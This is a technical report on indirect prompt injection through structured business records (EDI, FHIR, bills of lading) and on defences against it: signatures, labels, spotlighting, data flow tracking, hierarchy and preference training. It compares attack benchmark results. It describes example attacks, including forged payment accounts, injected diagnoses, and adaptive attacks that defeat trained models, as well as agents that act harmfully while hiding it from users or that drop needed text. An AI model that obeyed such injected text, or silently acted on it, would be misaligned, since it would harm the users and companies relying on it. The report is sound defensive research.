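AS2 is a standard for sending X12, EDIFACT and other business messages over the web. Moberg and Drummond (2005), in *MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP*, describe a full exchange in four steps:

1. The sender calculates a hash of the message (a short value that changes if the message does), signs it, and encrypts the message.
2. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the signature.
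3. The receiver returns a signed receipt that contains the hash of what arrived.
4. The sender compares that hash with its own copy.

If the checks succeed, the receiver knows which company sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. The sender also has evidence of delivery. But AS2 lets trading partners decide whether to sign messages. Of the 12 combinations of signing, encryption and receipts that the standard lists, only one gives all of these protections.

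The smallest unit that AS2 secures is the interchange, the complete package between the opening and closing envelope segments. Suppose a shop copies a customer's order comment into an interchange for its supplier and signs it. The signature is valid and covers the comment, although the shop didn't write the comment and may not have read it. If the supplier's software trusts everything in a signed interchange, it will trust the comment as if it came from the shop.

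Stronger cryptography would not change this. *AS2 Specification Modernization* (Petta, 2026), a draft revision of the standard, requires support for a stronger hash method and bars the older ones that the 2005 version allowed, but the interchange is still the smallest unit that can be signed. X12 and EDIFACT also have their own security mechanisms, which AS2 neither requires nor forbids.

A signature on an electronic bill of lading has the same limit. If the carrier signs the whole document, the signature covers the shipper's description of the goods along with the carrier's own entries. A bank can confirm that the carrier issued the bill and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the carrier checked the description.

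In FHIR, a signature can sit in a separate resource called Provenance, which points to the signed record. HL7's *Digital Signatures* still classes this method as trial use, at maturity level 1. A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes. *Document Signatures*, a post on a health-security blog, explains that converting a FHIR resource from JSON to XML therefore breaks its signature, even though the meaning is preserved. To avoid this, the signer and checker need canonicalisation, a fixed way of writing the record with the same elements in the same order and encoding, as *fhir digital signatures* (2024) describes.

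Servers can also change a resource when they save it. HL7 suggests signing after the save, or using a canonical form that leaves out the parts a server changes. With the second option, a change in another resource that the signed one refers to could still alter the signed resource's meaning.

Serialising a record for a language model changes it much more than converting it from JSON to XML does. The receiving system therefore has to check the signature on the original record before it builds the prompt. The signature does not cover the sentences or tables that the system then writes.

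### Who wrote each field

FHIR's Provenance resource can also record who created or changed a record, when, and from what sources. It usually points to a whole resource, but it can point to a single element by using the element's identifier or, if the element has none, a path that HL7 defines. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* gives an example that records who collected a patient's race, and when, separately from the rest of the patient's details. A hospital could use the same method to record that a patient wrote one note and a physician entered the diagnosis.

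Security labels are short codes within the record. HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* allows a label on any element that can hold an extension, including most places where free text appears. Software has to search the whole resource to find these labels, so an earlier HL7 draft added a flag in a fixed place that indicates whether to search.

HL7 is now applying these tools to content that AI has written. The current development build of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* guide requires a label on every resource that AI has produced or changed, even if AI changed only one element. Labels on individual elements are optional, as is a Provenance resource, which can identify the model, the prompt, the input records and any person who reviewed the result. Readers can't tell from the label alone how much of the resource came from AI or whether a clinician checked it.

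An earlier build of *AI Transparency on FHIR* gives the example of a hospital that receives a PDF of lab results, which an AI system turns into FHIR resources for the patient and the results. A label gives the hospital a reason to compare those values with the PDF and to ask where the PDF came from, since the values could otherwise look like ones from the laboratory's own system.

However, the label marks the use of AI, which is a poor guide to whether text is hostile. An accurate AI summary gets the label, but a note typed by a patient does not, even if it contains injected instructions. Labels also rely on the sender to add them, like the status code on a FHIR narrative. If the sender omits the label, by mistake or on purpose, the record looks like any other to the receiver.

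No known study has measured how often these marks survive serialisation. The two FHIR programs described earlier suggest that the marks can easily be lost. Ehtesham and colleagues' agent does not request Provenance resources, and Pator's programs remove the field that identifies who requested a drug. These examples show that a developer has to preserve this information deliberately, but two research programs cannot establish what hospitals usually do.

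Even if a label reaches the prompt, the model receives it only as more text. The label is more useful to the software that builds the prompt, which can leave out an untrusted field, mark it, or restrict what the agent may do after reading it.

### Marking untrusted text inside the prompt

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, introduced spotlighting, Microsoft's version of content tagging, the defence that PIBench tested on loan files. It has three forms:

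- Delimiting puts a mark at the start and end of the untrusted text.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding rewrites the text in another form, such as base64, which capable models can still read.

In each case, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey the text that carries it.

Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to answer with a single keyword instead of doing the task. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, a warning in the system prompt barely lowered the attack success rate. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on four language benchmarks. Encoding caused many errors on GPT-3.5-Turbo but few on GPT-4.

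These results come from 2023 models and one simple kind of attack, so they are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed on current models. But they show that marking text throughout can work much better than marking only its edges. An attacker who learns the delimiters can also imitate them, which is why Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters alone.

They recommend generating a new random mark for each request. If the mark has k characters from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is 1/N^k. With five characters from a set of 32, that is about one in 34 million. The random field names that Choi and colleagues tested use the same idea.

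It is less clear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues expected the marks to make boundaries more obvious, but acknowledge that they do not know the mechanism. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. It found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text, which made the model less likely to act on the attack. Google expected the defence to be weaker in some languages, which is a concern for shipping documents from many countries. Marks inside part numbers or drug names could also lead to copying errors, but neither paper measured this.

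Tagging works only if the model follows the rule for tagged text. The tag, the rule and the untrusted text all enter the model in the same sequence of tokens, and nothing outside the model prevents it from acting on the tagged text. Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Some callers imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but current language models have no such channel.

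Tagging also does not determine what a model may do with the data. In PIBench, for instance, the agent could not use tagging to detect that a due-diligence report was forged.

### What a value may be used for

Data flow tracking lets ordinary software make that decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, argues that a value can be dangerous because of what it influences as well as what it contains. An account number from an unknown invoice is harmless in a summary but could be costly if a payment is sent to it.

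Three systems combine tracking with a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the actions, and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted data. Jacob and colleagues' agents divided the work in the same way but passed only simple values between the models. With tracking, longer text can also pass through the system because the text keeps its label.

The basic rule for labels is short. If a value z comes from two values x and y, its label combines theirs:

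label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. Each value's confidentiality label lists the people who may read it, and only people on both lists may read a result that combines two values. If sales and legal staff may read a contract, and sales and warehouse staff may read a shipment record, only sales staff may read a summary of both.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies that cover most practical cases. An agent may take an important action, such as a payment, only if the decision and the specified details come from trusted data. It may send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

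The three systems apply these ideas differently:

- In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before any data arrives. *SPA* explains that each value then carries a record of its source and permitted recipients, which the software checks against rules written for each tool.
- Microsoft's FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans as it goes along. The software hides each untrusted value in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name. The model may open a variable, but the software then treats its later decisions as untrusted.
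- In SPA, the planning model writes one complete plan from six permitted types of step. Software checks every step before any tool runs, and rejects the whole plan if one tool call breaks a rule. Results keep their labels when a later request uses them.

The last feature matters because an attack can take effect after a delay. In SPA's example, an agent reads an invoice with a false payment account on Monday and saves the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the label from Monday were lost, the false account would look like part of the agent's own memory.

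SPA also tracks influence through decisions. If a plan books a refrigerated bay only when the remark mentions frozen goods, the booking depends on the remark even though it contains none of the remark's words. SPA labels every step in that branch as untrusted, and the booking tool's policy may then forbid the booking.

### The shipment remark, step by step

Suppose a clerk asks the freight company's assistant to tell the dock team when shipment 20417 arrives and how to handle it. The remark is "Keep upright; call the dock before unloading". A system that combines the two-model design with tracking could proceed as follows:

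1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and a list of tools, but not the record. Its plan is to look up the shipment, extract the handling instructions, and send them to the dock team with the delivery date.
2. Software retrieves the record and labels each value. The company's own system assigned the identifier and the date, so they are trusted. An outside forwarder wrote the remark, so it is untrusted.
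3. Software stores the remark in a variable. The planning model never receives its words.
4. The quarantined model reads the remark and returns the two instructions. The software labels this answer untrusted as well, because a summary of a stranger's words is no more reliable than the original.
5. Before the message goes out, software checks the policy. The recipient must be trusted, but the text may be untrusted. The dock team's address comes from the company's directory, so the message passes.

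If the remark had instead contained an instruction to send a customer's contract, the agent would not have sent it, because the plan has no step for retrieving a contract and the quarantined model has no tool for retrieving one. At worst, the remark could change the text that the dock team receives.

If the clerk instead asked the assistant to notify the contact named in the remark, the recipient would be an untrusted value, so the software would block the message or ask a person to approve it.

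Text also loses this protection if it reaches another system without its label. Another assistant that reads the dock team's messages may then treat the forwarder's words as a colleague's. To prevent this, a company would have to preserve labels between systems or label the incoming message as untrusted again.

### Security and utility in tests

Microsoft tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent without policy checks fell to 152 injections, after the researchers removed misjudged cases. FIDES fell to 21 without policy checks and to none with them. Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the planning model could still choose to open a variable, so the checks were needed to stop the rest.

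The zero depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels covered every attack in the test. A company has no list of the attacks on its own records, so it has to predict which fields an outsider might control.

The checks also prevented ordinary work. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
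|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With checks, the ordinary agent did badly in three of the four areas because reading one untrusted value restricted everything it did afterwards. FIDES avoided some of that loss by hiding such values. Travel was the exception because many of its tools could safely act on untrusted data, while GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

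Some of the failures were intentional, because many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. An accounts department would face the same conflict if it wanted an agent to pay whatever account an invoice named.

SPA's test used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests:

| Test | Attack success, no label checks | Attack success, label checks | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, label checks |
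|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

On the original benchmark, only four of 949 attacks succeeded without label checks, because the hostile text never reached the planning model. The checks stopped those four but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. These figures alone are weak grounds for leaving the checks off, because most of the attacks tried to give the agent new instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Labels are meant to guard against false values in a legitimate plan, and the benchmark contains few of those. In Choi and colleagues' test, strict tracking stopped every agent data injection, but it also greatly reduced the number of completed tasks.

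The remaining 0.2% in the second test overstates the danger because the benchmark counted two attacks as successes even though SPA had already rejected the plan. *SPA* also warns that this attack is a weak test of hostile text that stays in memory until a later request triggers it.

Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because systems with tracking have to finish without help, while the ordinary agent may act without approval. Real products often ask a person before important actions. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs, and find that even basic tracking can reduce the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

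Their own agent, Prudentia, can also ask a person to endorse untrusted text. If an email lists ten tasks, the agent can carry out all ten after one endorsement instead of ten approvals. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia. These counts come from runs without attacks and assume the person approves. If the person misses hostile text, an endorsement can give it full authority, so the software should show exactly the words the model will receive, including any that the original page hides.

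### False values and who writes the rules

A false value can influence an action without breaking any rule. Suppose the forwarder's remark contains a false statement that the crate may lie on its side. The quarantined model extracts the statement accurately, the policy permits untrusted handling text in messages, and the dock team lays the crate on its side and damages the goods. A stricter policy could block such text, but it would also block the genuine instruction to keep the crate upright. Kearns's redesigned hospital application had a similar weakness because its agents had to use the clinician's notes that contained the false diagnoses.

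Wrong labels give attackers another route. In one FIDES test, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid each transaction's subject line as untrusted but treated the amount as trusted. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But the sender of a transfer chooses its amount, so these labels could let a stranger influence an important action.

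The same mistake is easy to make with signed EDI. If a company labels every field in a signed message as trusted, it also trusts any customer comment that its partner copied in. The company should use the signature only to label the sender, and should label each field according to who supplied it.

The organisation that runs the agent has to make most of these decisions. *SPA* assumes that the deployer's labels and policies are correct, and warns that errors can block safe work or allow unsafe actions. CaMeL likewise depends on the rules for each tool. A vendor can supply defaults for common tools, but only the freight company knows whether a forwarder may change a delivery date, and only the hospital knows who may change a dose. For the invented shipment, part of the policy might look like this:

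| Value | Who supplied it | Permitted use | Use that needs another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment identifier | The company's own system | Finding the record | None |
| Gross weight | The shipper | Provisional unloading plan | Choosing a crane or calculating charges |
| Consignee | The customer's order | Preparing delivery papers | Changing the delivery address |
| Remark | The forwarder | Informing dock staff | Choosing a recipient or releasing goods |

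Writing such rules takes work, but companies can start from the guides that EDI partners agree on, which already define each field, and from DCSA's definitions, which distinguish the shipper's text from the carrier's. *SPA* suggests that finer rules could recover some of the lost tasks, for instance by setting a separate trust requirement for each detail of an action. It also suggests raising a value's label after an explicit check. Once the warehouse scale confirms 1,240 kg, software could mark the weight as trusted and let the agent choose a crane, while the remark stays untrusted.

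## Can models learn to treat fields as data, and how well do current ones do it?

Models can learn to treat fields as data, but not reliably enough for a company to depend on training alone. In tests published in 2026, attack success rates ranged from below 1% to above 90%, depending on the model and how the tester counted successes. Some trained models also resist attacks partly by dropping text the user needs. Data flow tracking does not avoid this problem, because even in a two-model design, one of the models must read the shipment remark and report it correctly.

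### Using a direction without obeying it

A model should report a direction in a record or use it in a plan, as with the remark about calling the dock, but should not take it as an order to itself. A model that ignored every direction would pass most injection tests, but dock staff would not get the ones meant for them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) draws the same distinction. Quoted text, JSON, XML, YAML, file attachments and tool results have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. A user or developer can grant them some authority in unquoted text. In one example, a shop's developer tells the model to adapt its style to a customer's stated preferences but to ignore anything that would change the substance. The customer's preferences ask for a thank-you line and free shipping, and the correct reply includes the thank-you line but refuses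 the free shipping.

OpenAI wants the model to weigh relevance and risk when a tool result contains instructions that the user may have meant it to follow. Suppose the clerk asks the freight assistant to carry out the handling instructions for shipment 20417. Calling the dock is clearly intended and low risk, so the assistant can do it. If the remark also included an instruction to change the delivery address, the assistant should check with the clerk first, because a mistake could be costly.

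The rule covers FHIR records and electronic bills of lading in JSON by name. It does not mention EDI or CSV, but it covers them when they arrive as attachments or tool results. If a developer pastes raw, unquoted EDI into the user's message, the model has to infer where the outside text begins and ends. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

### The instruction hierarchy

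Researchers at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It trains a model to rank instructions by the role of the message that contains them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the current order as system, developer, user and tool. They define the rule with sets of responses. B₀ contains every possible response, and each role i, starting with the highest, allows a set Cᵢ:

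Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the 2024 training taught models to follow compatible requests and ignore conflicting ones, including requests for unrelated tasks.

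A rule that covers only conflicting instructions is not enough for business records. The remark's instruction to phone the dock does not conflict with anything the clerk asked for, so a model that follows the rule literally could obey it. The Model Spec addresses this by giving tool results no authority unless someone grants it.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI strengthened the hierarchy in GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its responses. Each exercise set a simple high-priority rule, such as writing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote lower-priority messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, tested them on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revised them. A short program then scored the response. Some exercises only looked as if they called for a refusal, so that the model couldn't score well by refusing whenever it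 saw a password. Without those exercises, the average score on tests of avoiding needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Training raised the share of prompt injections that GPT-5 Mini resisted on an internal OpenAI test from 44% to 100%. The untrained version had scored 100% on PIBench's loan files without tagging, so a perfect score against one set of fixed attacks does not reliably predict performance against another.

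People who could revise their attacks still broke the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack it, with bonuses for success:

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| With hierarchy training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| With training and an output monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The training made GPT-5 Mini slightly worse in ordinary use. When its chat responses were compared with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 71% to 66%. The human attackers worked on the same types of task as the training exercises, so the attackers' success rates may not apply to an agent that reads business records.

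### Separate channels and preference training

StruQ, another early training method, gives instructions and data separate channels. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) explains that ordinary software puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted data into different message types, and the model learns to follow instructions only from the prompt's channel. The special tokens that mark each channel are reserved for the system's designer. To use StruQ, a company has to change the interface and retrain the model, which *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes may be difficult with a closed model.

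SecAlign keeps the separate channels and changes the training. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe how its best-known version, Meta-SecAlign, builds each training example:

1. Software takes an ordinary request with some accompanying data.
2. It inserts an instruction from a different example at the start or end of the data.
3. The original model answers the request without the inserted text. This is the preferred response.
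4. The original model answers the inserted instruction instead. This is the rejected response.
5. Training makes the preferred response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, when the model receives the altered data.

Meta-SecAlign does well against fixed attacks, but the strongest adaptive attacks, including the one in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), succeed against it more than 95% of the time. Meta-SecAlign already puts data in its own channel, so separate channels are not enough by themselves.

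Chen and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the training formula. Let x be the altered input, w the preferred response and l the rejected one. The model in training assigns probabilities p, and the original model assigns p₀:

M = log[p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − log[p(l | x) / p₀(l | x)]

loss = −log σ(βM)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. Training lowers the loss by raising M, which measures how much more the new model favours w over l than the original model did. But the original model's input in this comparison also contains the attack. Where the attack badly misled the original model, even a modest improvement makes M large, so training does less to improve the new model further on the examples that need it most.

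Their method, SecPO, replaces p₀(w | x) and p₀(l | x) with the original model's probabilities given the clean input. This maintains the training signal on those examples. SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacking model generates eight versions in each of 30 rounds, using feedback on earlier attempts, and training uses the best of the 240.

Chen and colleagues ran this search on a small Llama model and reused the saved attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B:

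| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | No security training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Attack success, fixed AgentDojo attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, adaptive AgentDojo attack, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, fixed attacks on the DTap platform | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The adaptive test used 80 cases, so the percentages correspond to 65, 63 and 7 broken cases. Meta-SecAlign looked strong against AgentDojo's fixed attacks but prevented only two breaks when the attacker could adapt. SecPO did much better against an attack it had not been trained on, although that result comes from the team that built it.

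In 481 DTap cases, the injected instruction concerned the same subject as the user's task, which makes these cases relevant to health records. In one, an agent had to diagnose a patient, and the injected instruction was to give a plausible wrong diagnosis. Attacks in this group succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. These results do not show whether SecPO would help against a false clinical note that contains no instruction, like those that still worked against Kearns's redesigned application.

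SecPO trains a model to respond as the original model would have if nobody had inserted the attack. This suits hostile text, but a model that treated the shipment remark the same way would leave the call to the dock out of its answer. One result suggests that SecPO does not generally cause such omissions. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which retrieved data should change what the agent does next, the model completed 71.7% of ordinary tasks both before and after the training.

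### A separate representation for data

Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A word normally has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's rules or a forwarder's remark. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this would turn (x, y) into (−y, x). The software that runs the model decides which text counts as data. For example, an email service would label all incoming emails as data.

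This is closer than tagging is to the separate control channel that telephone companies adopted. The label is not text, so an outsider cannot type it into a remark. But the model still has to learn what the rotation means, and nothing outside the model enforces the distinction. As with data flow tracking, the labels have to be correct. In a comparison of eight angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the best score for separating instructions from data, at 71.4%.

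### When a model drops the text

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes models that use an injected sentence as data from models that leave it out, which an ordinary attack success rate does not do. In one kind of task, the model has to list every university that a document mentions, and the researchers insert a question asking which state another university is in. If the model names the state, it has obeyed the injected text; if it adds the university to its list, it has used the text as data; and if the university is missing, it has dropped the text.

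The benchmark has 1,168 examples, which also cover counting, translation and editing. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how differently three defences achieve their security:

| Defence | Obeyed the text | Dropped the text | Used it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

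The rows may not add up to 100%, because a model can both translate a question and answer it. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially optimised tokens to the input. This left the model almost as resistant as Meta-SecAlign, but the model dropped the text about twice as often, a difference the first column doesn't show.

Among commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the inserted text in 14.8% of examples and dropped it in 32.3%. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it in 36.6% and dropped it in 9.6%. Obeying usually meant answering a harmless question, so these figures do not measure how often a model would leak data. In a second test with 252 agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never used the attacker's tool, but they dropped the inserted text in 27% to 47% of cases.

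Hermon and colleagues used fixed attacks, so ASIDE and the other defences might do worse against an attacker who adapted to them.

They also ask when a system should drop a suspicious sentence. If α is the probability that the sentence is hostile, C_fid the cost of losing a genuine one and C_sec the cost of obeying a hostile one, the system should drop it when:

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Suppose losing a genuine handling note costs the freight company $500 in damaged goods, and a successful attack on an assistant that can release shipments costs $50,000. The assistant should then drop a note if the chance that it is an attack exceeds about 1%. If the assistant can only write summaries and a bad summary also costs $500, the threshold is 50%. A company can avoid much of this choice by using data flow tracking, which keeps the note but prevents it from triggering actions.

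Training can also directly reduce how often models drop text. Hermon and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign to prefer using the text over dropping it, and dropping it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which the training had not included, the model dropped the text in 16.8% of examples, down from 53.5%, and the share in which it obeyed the text stayed near 1%. So part of the loss comes from what developers train for, and training on genuine handling notes and dosage directions might reduce it for business records.

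### Attacks on current models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models acting as office, coding and computer-use agents, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

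The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign was also tested, and it was not among the more resistant models despite its special training to resist injection. The organisers saved at most nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, and they saved 217 for Meta-SecAlign, so participants must have broken it in at least 25 scenarios.

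The competition's models date from 2025. When the organisers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* (November 2026) covers more recent models. It adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent leaks data or does other serious damage. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models. Results for some of them, and for Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor added later, are as follows:

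| Model | Attack success | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, in which case Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% represents five successful attacks. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test does not show which is safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed more often than Kimi K3, so a newer model can be worse, and a company has to repeat its own tests whenever it changes models.

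### Why the tests disagree

Published results for the same model can differ widely. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. PromptArmor's figure for Opus 5 is 10.0%. All three figures can be correct because the tests used different attacks, tasks, and ways of counting success.

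Tests of injection resistance differ in whether the attacker can adapt. VentureBeat compared the disclosures that AI developers published in spring 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connections to outside services. Anthropic hired people to attack Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser and revise their attempts, and 31.5% of those attempts succeeded with the product's safeguards off. Because the tests differed, these numbers do not show that GPT-5.5 is safer.

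Safeguards outside the model also lowered the browser rate for Opus 4.8, to 0.5%. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's own browser products include these safeguards, but developers who use the model through its API don't get them. A hospital that built its own FHIR agent on the API could not assume that the 0.5% rate applied to it.

The attack success rate also depends on whether attempts or submissions are counted. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

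*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), from the AI-testing company Alice, uses a counting method that produces much higher figures. It tested eight models on 147 office scenarios in fields such as finance, law and customer support. Each scenario ran three times, and a model failed it if any run scored below 7 out of 10 for security. On average, the models failed 75% of the scenarios, which would correspond to about 37% of runs if every run had the same independent chance of failure.

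Alice's definition of failure is also broader. In one scenario, an outside party's memo falsely claimed that a confidential legal analysis was no longer privileged, and seven of the eight models included the analysis in a summary. A model could therefore fail by accepting a false legal claim, without mistaking data for a command. Alice's scores come from a jury of eight AI models, whereas FrontierBreach and most of the competition's scenarios used programs to check what the agent did.

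Newer models did better when Alice repeated the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed 58% of scenarios. Cohen and Simon Segal give Opus 4.8's failure rate as 17% in the text but 24% in a table, and the table's count of 35 failures supports the higher figure.

The testers' commercial interests also differ. PromptArmor and Alice sell security services and benefit from high failure rates, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and benefit from low ones. Each tester chose which attacks to use and how to count them, so these interests could have influenced the results without making any of the figures false. Several competing developers and a government institute backed the competition, so favouritism towards one model is less likely there.

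### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk, because an outsider can often send many records. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the competition, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one success. At 8.5%, that chance is above 99.9%. At the 0.5% rate, a company that received 10 hostile records a day could expect one successful attack about every 20 days.

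Real attempts are not independent. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of succeeding, and participants had spread their attempts evenly, at least one attempt would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. The actual number was 13, so some scenarios were probably much easier to attack than others. The formula could overstate or understate the risk for a particular company, depending on its records and tools.

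Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, show a similar pattern. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, it was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attempts succeeded.

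Participants in the competition saw the conversation and the model's reply, and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas an outsider filling in a shipping form, such as a freight forwarder, may see only whether the shipment moved. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn.

### Tests on structured fields

The competition, FrontierBreach, Alice's test and the developers' disclosures do not report separate results for structured fields. The competition came closest, because its office scenarios put hostile text in fields of a tool's result, such as a message or a product review. Attacks succeeded more often in those scenarios (4.8% of attempts) than in coding (2.5%) or computer use (3.1%). But Dziemian and colleagues did not compare types of field, or compare the same text inside and outside a record.

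Developers have concentrated on uses other than business records. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing, but these gains may not carry over to business records. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as vulnerable when it operated a computer as when it used office tools, so a model's score in one setting can be a poor estimate of its score in another.

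The published training methods do not focus on records either. SecPO used general requests and passages, and Guo and colleagues used simple rules about the form or content of a response. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* describes training on pairs of text-processing instructions, using programs to produce the correct and incorrect responses. No known public training set trains a model to treat the free-text fields of FHIR resources or EDI messages as data.

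PIBench is still the closest test of whether models treat fields as data, although it used a fixed set of attacks. It found that a loan applicant's structured record was only slightly safer than an uploaded document.
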